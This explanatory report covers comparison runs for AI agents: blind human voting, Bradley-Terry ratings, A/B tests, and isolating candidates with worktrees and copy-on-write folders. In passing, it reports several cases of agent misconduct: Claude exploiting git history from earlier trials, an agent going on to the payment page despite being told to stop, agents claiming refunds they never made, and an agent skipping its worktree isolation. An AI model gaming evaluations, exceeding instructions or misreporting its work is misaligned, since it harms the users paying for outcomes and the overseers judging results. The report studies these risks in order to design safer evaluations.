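# Comparing AI agents side by side: human choice of a winner and evaluation runs without real side effects

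## Why competing runs should not act before a choice is made

In a comparison run, two or more AI models attempt the same task so that somebody can either pick the best result and use it or find out which model does better work. People already compare chatbots this way, but chatbots only write text. Comparison is harder with models that can send email, spend money or change files, because several of them may complete the same task when at most one should.

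With chatbots, the losing attempt hardly matters, because a bad answer wastes only the time it takes to read. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day contest held online and at COLM 2026, a language-model conference in San Francisco. A visitor wrote a question, two anonymous models answered side by side, and the visitor voted for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site showed the models' names only after the vote.

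An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a shell (a program that takes typed commands), a browser or an email account. Definitions differ, but the AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 such products, notes that they tend to stress autonomy, goals and long, complex tasks. The tools matter most for a comparison run, because the losing agent may already have used them to write to a customer before anyone compares the two agents.

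Each attempt in a comparison run is a candidate, which includes everything the model produced or tried to do. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a "trial" and distinguishes its transcript from its outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by writing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Unlike a chatbot's candidate, which is only a transcript, an agent's candidate also includes an outcome, which may be stored on somebody else's computer.

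A side effect is a change that a run makes outside its own working copy, such as a sent email, a payment or a published software package. A live system is a computer, account or service that people or organisations outside the evaluation actually use. To keep side effects away from live systems, evaluators put each run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the run can read, change and reach.

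A sandbox with an open internet connection only partly prevents real side effects. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a site where two anonymous agents carry out a user's instruction at the same time, each on its own cloud machine. Its sample instruction is to upload a CV from the desktop to Slack, a workplace messaging service, and send it to the "Jobs" channel. The agents have separate desktops but would share a real Slack channel, so if both succeeded, they would post the CV twice.

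### One refund, three models

Suppose a shop asks three models to refund a $40 order and email the customer, and a member of staff will pick the best attempt. If each model acts immediately, the customer receives $120 and three emails. Waiting until the staff member has chosen, and then carrying out only the winning attempt, limits this to $40 and one email. Such tasks are ordinary. In a similar sample test from Anthropic, the agent has to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation.

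The gap widens when the candidates disagree or when none of them is any good.

| What happens | Each model acts at once | Effects wait for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| All three refund $40 | $120, three emails | $40, one email |
| One refunds $100 by mistake and loses | $180, three emails | $40, one email |
| All three refund $40, but staff reject every attempt | $120, three emails | $0, no email |

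If n candidates all act before a choice is made, their side effects add up to E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ, where Eᵢ is the effects of candidate i. If they wait, only the winner's effects, E_w, occur, or none if nobody wins. When the candidates are identical, the excess from acting early is n − 1 times the effects of one, so it grows with every model added to the comparison.

The count is right only if effects add up, and some do not. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) discusses operations tied to a fixed identifier, so that repeating them leaves the same final state. If the shop's payment provider ties each refund to the order number, three requests for $40 may well produce one refund of $40. But if the requests are for different amounts, the amount refunded depends on the provider's rules and on timing, and the member of staff doesn't get to choose it. Ordinary email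 has no such protection against repeated actions.

### Four reasons for waiting

The plainest reason is that competing runs can duplicate effects, as in the refund example. This problem also occurs outside comparisons that a person judges. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software layer built to sit between agents and their tools, lists it among the gaps in current agent frameworks. When an agent pursues several plans in parallel with real tool calls, the effects of the abandoned plans remain.

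Interference between runs is less obvious, and it harms the customer and makes the comparison unfair. If the three models handle the refund one after another, the first might find that the shop owes the customer $40 and pay it. The second would then open the same order, find the money already returned, and correctly do nothing. The person comparing them would see one model that solved the problem and another that did nothing, even though the two faced different tasks.

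An earlier run can also help a later one. Anthropic reports that in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history, a record of changes to code, left by previous trials. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Fork, Explore, Commit* that parallel runs may edit the same file or install packages in the same folder, and without isolation they corrupt each other's work.

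Mohammadi and colleagues measured how often agents make conflicting changes when they share a live record. In a simulated shop, they told some agents to cancel a retail order and others to change its delivery address. With no coordination, four agents made an average of 3 conflicting changes per run and eight agents made 7. These figures do not transfer directly to competing candidates, which do not have opposing instructions. But candidates in a comparison run always act on the same order, file or booking, so they are bound to overlap.

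Arenas for agents therefore take care to match conditions. Wang and colleagues start both machines from the same image, with the same software versions and settings, and run the agents in parallel so that the outside world does not change between attempts. In *CoArena*, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) describe a similar arena that they built. They require identical inputs, which make the verdict "a comparison of agents rather than of conditions", and forbid the two desktops from sharing any changeable state while the agents work. However, their sandboxes can still reach public internet addresses, so two agents logged in to the same web account could interact through it despite having separate desktops.

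The staff member who typed the instruction wanted a refund to happen, so one could argue that every model had permission to make it. That reading seems wrong to me only if the permission covered the task and not each attempt at it.

The shop owed one refund, and the staff member had not yet seen any model's amount or wording. The staff member approves a particular candidate by choosing it. Arena, a public site for comparing models, defines an unauthorized action as one that goes beyond the user's request or permissions. A second and third refund fit that definition even if each model, taken alone, followed its instructions. Judges in Kovuru and Jannu's arena can also declare both results unacceptable, which means little if both have already taken effect.

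How much harm the other problems do depends on whether the agents' actions can be undone. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a holiday. The flight hold is refundable and the hotel will cancel for a fee, but nobody can take back the confirmation email. They also ran 500 trials of an email task in which the message should not have been sent, for instance because the plan behind it had lost to another. With no safeguard, all 500 messages were sent. With a method that cleans up afterward, 400 were still sent, because it cannot unsend a message. Holding each message until the decision stopped all 500, and in a matching set of 500 trials where sending was right, it still delivered every message.

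Research on speculative execution, a technique for saving time, arrives at the same rule. The system guesses an agent's next tool call and runs it early, then throws the result away if the guess was wrong. A wrong guess is much like a losing candidate. *SPECMEM* (2026) simulated streams of 400 calls and counted 124 wrong irreversible actions when the system ran every accepted guess. Refusing to run irreversible calls early reduced that number to zero by construction. It also delayed about 41 correct calls per stream, while about 214 safe ones still ran early.

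An agent can keep working while it waits for the choice. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* allows early execution of anything that only reads or only generates text, because discarding the result wastes only computation. It bars early execution of calls that immediately send an email or charge a card, however large the expected saving. Under this rule, each model in the refund example may look up the order, read the shop's policy and draft its email, but must wait to issue the payment or send the email.

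### Choosing a result and measuring a model

What happens after the choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the person wants a result to use, the system commits the winner, making its changes permanent and releasing its held effects, and discards everything from the other runs. Wang and Zheng describe a programming agent that tries several fixes for a fault at once and keeps only the one that passes the tests. In their basic design, the first attempt to succeed wins automatically. A person who wants to compare the attempts has to let all of them finish, so the system must hold their effects longer.

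Ranking models only requires rating them, so no candidate's effects ever need to be released to a live system, not even the winner's. The CV, for example, does not have to reach the "Jobs" channel. Wang and colleagues collected 2,201 usable votes from 1,058 users on 12 agents and turned them into chess-style ratings. The voters watched replays of each agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of its observations and actions. They sometimes preferred an agent that failed the task but made sensible progress or recovered from its errors.

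Ranking agents still requires knowing whether each one did the job, and a screen recording may be misleading about this. Anthropic cites a browser benchmark that checks whether an order exists in the shop's database, because a confirmation page is weak evidence that the order was placed. A check like this needs a database the agent can change, but a test database works as well as a real one.

Ties also have different consequences for the two purposes. A ranking can include a tie as valid data, but someone who wants a refund paid has to choose one candidate, because releasing both would pay the refund twice. The purposes can also overlap when a user brings a real task to an arena, votes, and then wants the winning result. The site can deliver a document right away, but for a booking it has to decide in advance whether a vote is also an instruction to book.

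### The A/B test as an alternative

Companies often compare software with A/B tests, in which the operator randomly assigns each user to one version and compares how the groups fare. In the refund example, three customers with a $40 claim each would get one model each. The refunds would be real, but the shop would pay each one only once, for a total of $120, which is what it owes.

Arena chose this design for its Agent Mode, where people bring their own work to an agent. Arena assigns each session to a randomly selected model and estimates how much better sessions go with that model than with an average one. The estimate uses signals such as whether the user marks the task as done, whether praise outnumbers complaints, and whether the agent fixes a mistake when the user points it out. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks and about 2 million tool calls. Some sessions run to hundreds of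 turns. A side-by-side vote would work poorly for them because after a few turns the two agents would have built different things, and the user's next instruction would suit only one of them.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) reports tests that randomly assigned each customer to one of two groups, so both groups went through the same seasons and sales campaigns and had a similar mix of problems. The same staff handled the difficult cases in both groups.

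An A/B test can measure what people do next, which a comparison run on a fixed task cannot. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how much this can matter. Two models each help 100 users with a routine email, and each produces a usable draft 90% of the time. The newer model's drafts are more often excellent, so 80 of its users come back with a difficult email and 10 with a routine one. For the older model, 10 come back with a difficult email and 80 with a routine one. The newer model succeeds on 70% of difficult emails and the older one on 30%, and they do equally well on routine emails. Yet over both rounds the older model scores about 87% and the newer one 81%, because the newer model's users brought it harder work.

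A comparison on the same emails would favour the newer model, but an A/B test on this measure would favour the older one. Both results are correct because they measure different things. Li shows that the two rankings must agree when the gap between the models on common tasks is large enough compared with the shift in what users ask. The example also shows a weakness in the measure, since a model could raise its score by steering people towards easy requests.

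Unlike an A/B test, a comparison run gives each candidate the same task, so a difference between two candidates cannot come from one having had a harder problem. It can also include a model that nobody is ready to release. Anthropic notes that A/B tests take days or weeks, need enough traffic, cover only changes that a company deploys, and reveal less about why one version did better. Some developers use both methods. *SkillChain* (2026) reports a one-week A/B test of a shopping assistant, with around 80,000 daily users in the test group, and a blind side-by-side comparison on 300 queries, though against a different baseline.

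An A/B test gives each customer a single attempt and nobody chooses a winner, so it doesn't help somebody who wants the best of three attempts at one refund. It does remove duplicated effects and most interference between runs, but the problems of authority and irreversibility remain. Arena's *Product Changelog* records that in August 2026 Arena let users connect their code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. The agent delivered its work as a pull request, a proposed change that the user can inspect before accepting. Arena also publishes an index of unauthorized actions drawn from real users' sessions, and every action it counts had already happened before anyone scored it.

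## How a person compares the runs and picks one

Most side-by-side comparisons of agents follow the same procedure as chatbot arenas. Two agents attempt the same task, and a person reviews both attempts without knowing which model made which, then votes. Public arenas use the votes to rank models. A shop could follow the same steps to choose among three proposed refunds, but it would act on the result, so a careless vote would do more harm there than in an arena.

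### One comparison, step by step

An example from Computer Agent Arena, the site that Wang and colleagues built, shows each stage. A user had a contract open as a PDF and asked the agent to password-protect it, then reopen the file to verify the encryption.

On this site, the user chooses an operating system and a starting desktop, and can add files, web pages or a code repository. The site then draws two agents at random and starts both at once with the same setup and instruction. At each step, an agent receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as a click or typed text. It can also declare the task finished, give up, or ask the user a question. A run stops after at most 50 steps.

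The site captures the screen before and after every action and marks the clicks and keystrokes on the images. The user then watches the two replays side by side. In the PDF example, one agent set the password, saved and closed the file, reopened it and entered the password in 36 steps. The other repeatedly typed the password into a box it had failed to activate.

The user then fills in a form, choosing the better agent or marking the comparison as a tie or as two bad attempts, and rating each result as correct, partially correct or wrong. In this example, the user preferred the first agent and rated its result correct. The site reveals the agents' names only after the vote. The winner was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the loser was UI-TARS-1.5.

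Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation out of the vote, but other information can bias a voter. *LH-Bench* (2026) describes a voting page for website designs that also hides a model judge's scores and randomly swaps left and right in case people favour one side. A model's output may also contain the model's name, and Kovuru and Jannu exclude a comparison from their ratings if any text visible to the judge named a model.

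Somebody who only wants a result may have less reason to judge blind. If the shop knows that one model often reports refunds it never made, that is useful evidence about that model's attempt. Such knowledge has to be excluded only when the comparison is meant to measure the models. One compromise is to vote blind, then look at the names and check the winner again before using it.

Attempts can also be presented without a replay. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents build browser games and the participant plays both before voting. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds voting to a code editor. A programmer sees two suggested completions, one above the other, and accepts either one with its own key combination. Accepting a suggestion inserts it into the program and counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. The programmer can choose and use a suggestion in one step because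 neither suggestion has any effect until it is accepted.

### What Computer Agent Arena found

Wang and colleagues collected 3,418 votes, 1,773 from members of the public and 1,645 from paid participants. They removed votes involving duplicate instructions, requests unrelated to using a computer, technical failures or the weakest models, leaving 2,201 for the ratings. Of the 1,058 users, 821 were paid and 237 were not. According to an appendix, 682 of the usable votes came from paid participants, so the remaining 1,500 or so came from at most 237 people. The ratings therefore depend heavily on the tastes of a fairly small group.

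The 12 agents date from 2024 and 2025, and even the best of them failed often. Users marked about 52% of the attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 as correct, compared with 37% for OpenAI's Operator and 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Roughly a third of all votes were ties or "both bad".

Wang and colleagues had three annotators independently label the same 100 trajectories and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.78 for correctness, 0.72 for preference, 0.70 for efficiency and 0.68 for safety. Wang and colleagues call this moderate to strong agreement. It was weakest on safety, which is unfortunate because a person about to release an agent's actions most needs to notice an unsafe one.

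The main finding is that correctness drives preference. Agents whose work users marked correct more often also won more often, and the relationship is close to linear. But each user gave both answers on the same form, so users who liked an agent may have been readier to mark its work correct. The pattern also doesn't hold for every pair of agents. Operator has a higher rating than CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, although users marked CoAct-1's work correct more often (42% against 37%). CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, so this exception may be noise.

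Win rates were also highest for agents that asked the user one or two questions, and lower for those that asked none or many. This makes sense, since instructions average 17 words and leave a lot out. But questions make it harder to compare agents fairly. If one agent asks the shop which email address to use and the other guesses, the first has information that the second lacks. That seems acceptable if the aim is to reward good questions. A shop that just wants the best refund would do better to give both agents the answer.

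### How votes become ratings

Arenas usually turn votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each agent a single number for its strength. If agents i and j have strengths βᵢ and βⱼ, the probability that a voter prefers i is

P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

The arena fits the model by finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. This corrects for the luck of the draw, since beating a strong opponent raises an agent's estimate more than beating a weak one. To make the strengths easier to read, Wang and colleagues convert them to the scale that chess uses, where R = 1000 + 400 log₁₀(e^β). In terms of ratings, the formula becomes

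P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Claude Sonnet 4 has a rating of 1167 and Operator has a rating of 1064, a difference of 103 points. Claude Sonnet 4's predicted win rate against Operator is therefore 1/(1 + 10^(−103/400)), or about 64%.

That 64% includes half of the ties, because the arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. If this pair ties in a third of its comparisons, as the average pair does, Claude Sonnet 4 would win outright about 48% of the time and Operator about 19%. Operator would therefore win or tie about half of their comparisons, despite being rated 103 points lower.

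A "both bad" vote also counts as half a win for each agent, here and in *3D GameDev Arena*. This is reasonable for a ranking, since neither a tie nor a "both bad" vote favours either agent. But two agents could keep the same ratings whether they both succeed at everything or both fail at everything. The difference matters to the shop, which can pay either refund after a tie but should pay neither after two bad attempts.

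Giving each agent a single strength also ignores what the task is. When Wang and colleagues rated tasks resembling those of an existing benchmark separately from the rest, the order of the agents changed. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*, which reports votes from inside a coding tool, notes that no model wins more than 80% of its comparisons and that low-ranked models beat the best one on some tasks. This is a good argument for comparison runs, because the top-rated model does not always produce the best attempt.

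One vote is very weak evidence of which model is better in general. A shop that picks one refund out of three may pick well and still learn almost nothing about which model to use next month. Kovuru and Jannu calculate that after n votes between two agents, the 95% margin of error on the difference in their ratings is at least 681/√n points, or about 68 points after 100 votes and 22 after 1,000. By the same formula, it takes nearly 50 direct votes to be confident that a gap of 103 points is real.

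### CoArena's rules for judges

Kovuru and Jannu, who make CoArena, published its design in September 2026. They state that every number in their paper is derived, simulated or illustrative, so the paper gives no evidence that the arena works well in practice. It is still useful because it sets out rules for handling problems that a simple vote does not solve.

A CoArena judge sees both replays, both final messages and any files the agents delivered. The judge can choose either side, call a tie, mark both as unacceptable, or decline to judge, which returns the comparison to the queue. The server doesn't send the agents' names to the judge's browser until the judge has voted.

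CoArena randomly assigns some comparisons to three judges instead of one to measure how often judges agree. It makes this assignment when it creates the comparison, because using whichever comparisons had attracted three votes would over-represent short and popular tasks.

CoArena also gives less weight to careless judges, such as those who keep choosing the left-hand side even though the sides are shuffled, or who often vote faster than anyone could read the results. The published margins of error account for the fact that one person's votes reflect the same leanings. In an invented example with five agents and 211 votes, the top two agents have ratings of 1140 and 1050, but their margins of error overlap. If only three judges had cast those votes, CoArena would not publish margins of error.

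The person who submitted a task may vote on it, but their vote doesn't count towards the rating if anyone else has voted. This is sensible for a public ranking, but a shop would need the opposite rule, since the staff member who knows the customer should decide.

Kovuru and Jannu describe a comparison in which a user asks two agents for the price of a nonstop flight from San Francisco to New York and tells them to stop before payment. One agent finds a nonstop fare and goes no further, while the other chooses a flight with a stop and continues to the payment page. Both runs finish in under seven minutes, and the first judge arrives about three hours later. These times are illustrative, but a long wait for a human judge is plausible, and the fare may well change in the meantime.

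### Separate desktops on a shared internet

Both arenas keep the two agents off each other's machines, but neither design stops them from reaching other people's machines over the internet. CoArena blocks only private network addresses, the kind that computers inside an organisation use. Wang and colleagues describe no restriction on the sites their machines can reach.

One of CoArena's sample tasks is to create a weekly meeting with two named attendees and send the invitation. The judge then checks whether each run sent one. If the calendar and the attendees are real, both agents can succeed only if the same two people are invited twice, and the judge's vote cannot withdraw the extra invitation. A test calendar would avoid this problem, but the open network does not require one.

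In the flight example, "stop before payment" is part of the instruction, and nothing in the described sandbox enforces it. The agent that reached the payment page had already gone further than the user wanted. CoArena can build an automatic check that fails any run containing a payment step, but the check runs only after the agent has paid. This design prevents a purchase only if the agent obeys the instruction or has no card details.

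As a precaution, Wang and colleagues left sites that require a login out of their preset web pages. Users could still open other pages, and about 8% of the setups they chose involved Google Workspace, Google's online office software. The sample instruction to post a CV to Slack also needs an account. The researchers later removed from their data the tasks that required internet accounts or payments, but this could not undo what an agent had already done, such as posting a message.

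### What reviewers miss

A replay shows only the screen, but some agents do much of their work elsewhere. CoAct-1, for example, can run code and call other software directly. Its developers reported a success rate of about 60% on a benchmark of scripted desktop tasks, but users of Computer Agent Arena marked only 42% of its work correct. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to tool calls that went wrong without any sign in the replay. Users saw that something had failed and marked the agent down. In a comparison with real consequences, a hidden action is more dangerous if the result looks fine. An agent could send a request from a script while its screen shows a finished document. A reviewer therefore needs both the recording and a list of the actions each candidate took or proposes to take.

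Long recordings are also tiring to watch. The PDF task took the winner 36 steps, so comparing three candidates of that length would mean viewing more than 100 screens. A reviewer in a hurry might watch only the beginning. Wang and colleagues tested a similar shortcut by cutting 100 pairs of trajectories to their first 15 steps and asking three annotators to vote again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the original, where 1 would mean the same order. The opening of a run is therefore informative, but it leaves out later mistakes and recoveries that change the verdict.

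People's standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 blind votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. It used only pairs of models whose versions never changed, so any trend had to come from the voters, the questions or the website. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and within the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across 14 pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it increased in every pair.

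The questions do not seem to explain this trend, since it remained when Chen and colleagues accounted for language, difficulty and topic. It also appeared among voters they could follow over time. But the choice between the two answers stayed stable, with no trend in the stronger model's share of the decisive votes in 2024.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a threshold. A voter picks the better answer if it meets the quality the voter now expects, and otherwise rejects both. The threshold rises as better models come out, but voters may still rank two old answers the same way. The study used chat answers, and nobody has shown the same drift for agents. If it does carry over, a shop's staff could still consistently pick the best of three refunds but would reject all three more often each year. Judging some fixed old examples alongside the new ones would reveal the drift, and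 Chen and colleagues show that this kind of correction works on their data.

The last problem gets worse with each additional candidate. Suppose several attempts are equally good and each deserves 7 out of 10, but a reviewer's scores vary around that by about one point. The reviewer picks the attempt with the highest score, which is usually one the reviewer overrated. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The middle column below gives the winner's average score if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

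| Candidates | Average score of the winner (true quality 7) | Chance that at least one failed attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 19% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8.2 | 41% |
| 10 | 8.5 | 65% |

The right-hand column applies the same idea to a yes-or-no check, assuming that every attempt has failed and that the reviewer mistakes one failure in ten for a success. The chance that the reviewer approves at least one failure is 10% with one attempt and 65% with ten.

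Picking the attempt with the highest score is still the right choice, because on average it finds a better attempt when the attempts really differ. But that score is not a reliable estimate of how good the winner is. A second reviewer who sees only the winner, and not its first score, gives a fair estimate. This matters most when releasing the winner will send money or messages, because someone must then decide whether it is good enough to release at all.

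### Whether speed sways the vote

Wang and colleagues looked at comparisons in which the user had marked both agents correct. The quicker agent did not consistently win, although on average the winners took about one step fewer and were about two seconds faster.

Cognition, the company behind the coding tool Windsurf, reports the opposite. Its Arena Mode gathered 40,000 votes in a week, and its leaderboard is subtitled "The People Want Speed". Two fast models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok Code Fast, beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Some models did better with less thinking time. For example, GPT 5.2 on its low setting beat the same model on medium.

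The two arenas collect votes at different times. Computer Agent Arena's users watch both replays before they fill in the form, so a fast agent gains little by finishing early. Arena Mode lets people vote as soon as the first model finishes, if its answer is good enough, so some votes may come from people who never saw the second answer. Those votes are evidence that users preferred not to wait for the second answer, but not that they judged the first one better.

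Chi and colleagues instead held back the faster suggestion until the slower one was ready, so that speed could not influence which one people chose. But the longer a pair took to appear, the less likely programmers were to accept either suggestion. To reduce the delay, Chi and colleagues sampled fast pairs more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Even so, they collected only 11,604 votes from 1,642 users after serving more than 4.5 million suggestions, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions.

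Cognition has an interest in the result, because its own model, SWE-1.5, is fast and ranks well on the leaderboard. It acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest and publishes margins of error, but it does not break the votes down by task or user. Its finding is still believable for the kind of work it covers. Each minute of delay holds up a programmer who is waiting to continue, but probably not someone who leaves an agent to process a refund. A comparison run that sends messages or money should in any case wait until all its candidates have finished. If a staff member approves the first acceptable refund, the shop has paid for three attempts without comparing them.

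### People, tests and model judges

A good way to choose helps a lot when agents are unreliable. If each of three attempts has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one succeeds 87.5% of the time, but picking one at random gives a good result only 50% of the time. The true gain from choosing well is smaller because real attempts are not independent and tend to fail together on hard tasks. That gain comes entirely from picking well, and the picker does not have to be a person.

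Automatic selection works best when someone can write down what success means. Kovuru and Jannu give the example of adding a column to a spreadsheet and saving it under a new name. A short program can confirm that the new file exists, that the sums are right and that the original has not changed. A person watching a replay could easily overlook a small change to the original. The program also applies the same standard to every candidate, which matters to developers who test a model many times a day. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, concludes that arenas cannot support such frequent testing because every data point needs a human vote.

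Finding people who are free to judge the runs is probably harder than paying them. Wang and colleagues estimate that one comparison costs about $1.24: $0.50 for the annotator, $0.72 for the models and about $0.02 for the two machines.

Where no test exists, a second model can act as the judge. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with a built-in checker model that reads the record of the run, the proposed answer and the latest screenshots. If the checker rejects the answer, the agent keeps working, using the checker's comments. The paper also describes Agent S3, which is closer to a comparison run. Agent S3 makes several attempts in parallel and summarizes what the agent did and what changed in each, then a judge model compares the summaries and picks one. The judge can get through many long runs, which would tire a human reviewer. But it reads only the summaries,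 so it cannot find a failed tool call that a summary leaves out.

Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *3DCodeBench*, provide the best evidence that software can substitute for human preferences. They asked 12 models to write programs that build 3D objects and collected about 3,100 human votes on the results. They also had software measure how closely images of each object resembled a reference. A model's average on this measure correlated strongly with its human rating (0.964).

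This supports ranking models automatically more than choosing between individual outputs automatically. Averages over many objects hide individual errors, so a measure can put 12 models in the right order and still often pick the worse of two particular objects. The method also needs a reference image of the right answer, which a user with a new task does not have. Gao and colleagues also showed voters only objects from programs that had run successfully, which excluded the most obvious failures.

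Predicting individual votes is a better test of a model judge. For this test, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides 6,858 comparisons between websites that agents built for real users. It includes a comparison only if the user spent between one and ten minutes with the sites, which excludes the hastiest votes. It also leaves out ties, so a judge that does well on these data may still fail to recognize when two sites are equally good.

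Human choice works best when success depends on who is asking. Another of CoArena's sample tasks is to compare two shops' return policies and summarise the differences that matter to a buyer. A program can check that the summary mentions both shops, but only the buyer knows which differences matter. A person can also notice a problem that nobody thought to test for, such as a rude email sent with a correct refund. The person who will live with the result also has a claim to choose it, although whether a vote counts as permission to act is a separate question.

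Most real tasks have some parts a program can check and some that need a person's judgment, so it makes sense to divide the work. In the refund example, a program can check that each candidate proposes exactly $40, to the right customer, on the right order, with no other actions pending, and remove any that fail before the staff member sees them. The staff member then only has to compare the emails, which takes a minute and doesn't require replaying the runs. If no candidate passes, the program should report that there is no winner, because a person shown three failures and asked for the best will usually pick one.

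## Separate copies of files, processes and machines

Operators give each candidate its own copy of whatever it will change, which may be a folder of files or an entire computer, so that candidates don't alter one another's work. Methods that keep more things separate are usually harder to set up.

Suppose the shop's refund software sometimes rounds amounts incorrectly. The staff ask three models to fix the code and will keep the best fix.

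### Git worktrees

Programmers usually keep code in Git, which stores a project's files and their history in a repository. A worktree is an additional folder of working files attached to the same repository. The command `git worktree add ../fix-a` creates a folder and a new branch, or line of changes, both named fix-a. Three such commands give three models separate folders without copying the history.

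According to Git's manual page (2025), a new worktree shares everything with the main one except a few files, such as the record of which version it contains. All worktrees share branch names and, by default, the settings file, so if one model changes a repository setting, it changes for the others too. Each model can also read any code saved on the other branches and could copy a rival's repair, much as Claude gained an advantage from the git history of earlier trials in Anthropic's tests.

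By default, Git does not check out a branch in two worktrees at once, which stops two models from committing to the same branch by accident. An agent with shell access can override this with `--force`.

A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks. It lacks installed packages and .env files, where programmers keep passwords and settings, so most projects need to run a setup script for each candidate. Cursor's documentation page *Worktrees* advises against linking to one shared set of packages, because this can cause problems in the main folder. Installing the packages again for every candidate probably takes more time and disk space than any other part of this method.

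### Cursor's /best-of-n and Windsurf's Arena Mode

Cursor is a code editor with built-in agents. Its command `/best-of-n sonnet,gpt,composer fix the flaky logout test` gives one task to three models, each in its own worktree. The command only compares the runs. After picking a winner, the user can publish the changes directly from the winner's worktree or bring them into the main folder with `/apply-worktree`. According to Cursor's announcement, a parent agent also comments on the results and can combine parts of several attempts on request. A combined version needs its own review because it is a new candidate.

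When Cursor introduced these commands in spring 2026, it left the agent to manage worktrees. Users soon complained on the company's forum that edits were landing in the main folder. One wrote that the agent sometimes failed to create the worktree and carried on in the normal folder, which the user thought worse than stopping. A few complaints don't establish a failure rate, but they point to a weakness in the design, because a model that misunderstands its instructions can skip the isolation. Ordinary software should create the worktree before the agent starts, as it does in Cursor's newer Agents Window. But Cursor's editor still lists `/best-of-n` among its skills, which are written instructions for agents.

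Windsurf's Arena Mode also used worktrees. Cognition's launch post, *Wave 14* (January 2026), describes two agents working side by side with their names hidden. According to Cognition's documentation page, *Arena Mode*, the user could ask follow-up questions or accept changes in one session without affecting the other. Clicking "X is better" discarded the other conversations and moved every model to the chosen version, and the user's next instruction went to all the models again.

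Each vote therefore brought the agents back to a common starting point. This partly solves the problem of diverging sessions, which led Arena to avoid side-by-side votes for long tasks. However, the user paid for every model at every turn, so a pair priced at 6 and 4 credits cost 10 credits per request.

Arena Mode ran on an agent called Cascade, which no longer exists. *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* (2026), by Cognition, explains that Windsurf became Devin Desktop in June, with a new agent called Devin Local. *Devin Desktop Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Releasebot's collection of the program's release notes, dates the removal of Cascade to 8 September. According to Cognition's current documentation, the program no longer starts Cascade conversations, so nobody can start Arena Mode as originally designed. Devin Local can still work in a separate worktree, and a Merge button brings its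 changes back. Since October, users have also been able to view up to eight sessions side by side and compare them by hand.

Old worktrees take up disk space, so both companies made their software delete them automatically. Cursor keeps 25 per machine by default, across all projects, and deletes older ones to make room. A reviewer who leaves a comparison open while starting many other tasks could lose a candidate before choosing. Devin Desktop had a similar limit of about 20 per workspace until October, when Cognition ended the automatic deletion.

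### What a worktree leaves shared

Separate files are not enough if the code also uses a database or an outside service. The sample setup script in Cognition's *Worktrees* copies the .env file from the original folder into each new worktree. Cursor's samples do the same, and one then runs a migration, a script that changes a database's structure. If the shop's setup script copied the .env file this way, all three models would receive the same passwords and, in most projects, the same database.

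Suppose two models share a database, and the first renames a column from "amount" to "amount_cents" as part of its repair. The second model's code still uses "amount", so its tests fail even if its repair is correct, and a reviewer would blame the wrong model. Galarza, a developer who writes a newsletter on AI engineering, warns that parallel agents collide this way when they work on a web application with one database. His setup script gives each worktree its own uniquely named database.

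Local ports can cause a similar mistake. A port is a number that identifies a program's connection point on a computer. If the first model's test version of the shop's website already uses port 3000, the second model's version cannot start there. The second model may then open that address and test the first model's repair instead of its own.

Shared passwords matter most when they belong to a live system. If the .env file contains the shop's real key for its payment provider, three test runs in separate folders could issue three real refunds. The agents can also publish code before anyone has chosen a winner. Worktrees share the project's remote, the online copy of the repository, according to Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code. The operator can create a test key and a test database for each candidate, but Git does not do this.

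A worktree also does not stop an agent from editing files elsewhere on the disk. Cognition warns that projects relying on neighbouring folders may break inside a worktree, and suggests linking to those folders or copying the files. Links are quicker, but they let every candidate change the same neighbouring files.

### Copy-on-write folders

A full copy of the project folder would include the files that Git does not track, but copying a 10 GB folder three times is slow and takes 30 GB. Copy-on-write saves most of that time and space by copying a file only when a candidate changes it. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* describes a design in which the original folder is a read-only base layer and all changes go to a separate delta layer. The agent sees the two layers as one ordinary folder. If three candidates each change 50 MB of files, they need about 150 MB of extra space.

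Creating such a copy is fast because almost no data has to be moved. Anomalyco claims that *rift*, its experimental replacement for worktrees, copies a 10 GB folder in less than 0.1 seconds. The copy includes installed packages, so an agent can start work without a setup script.

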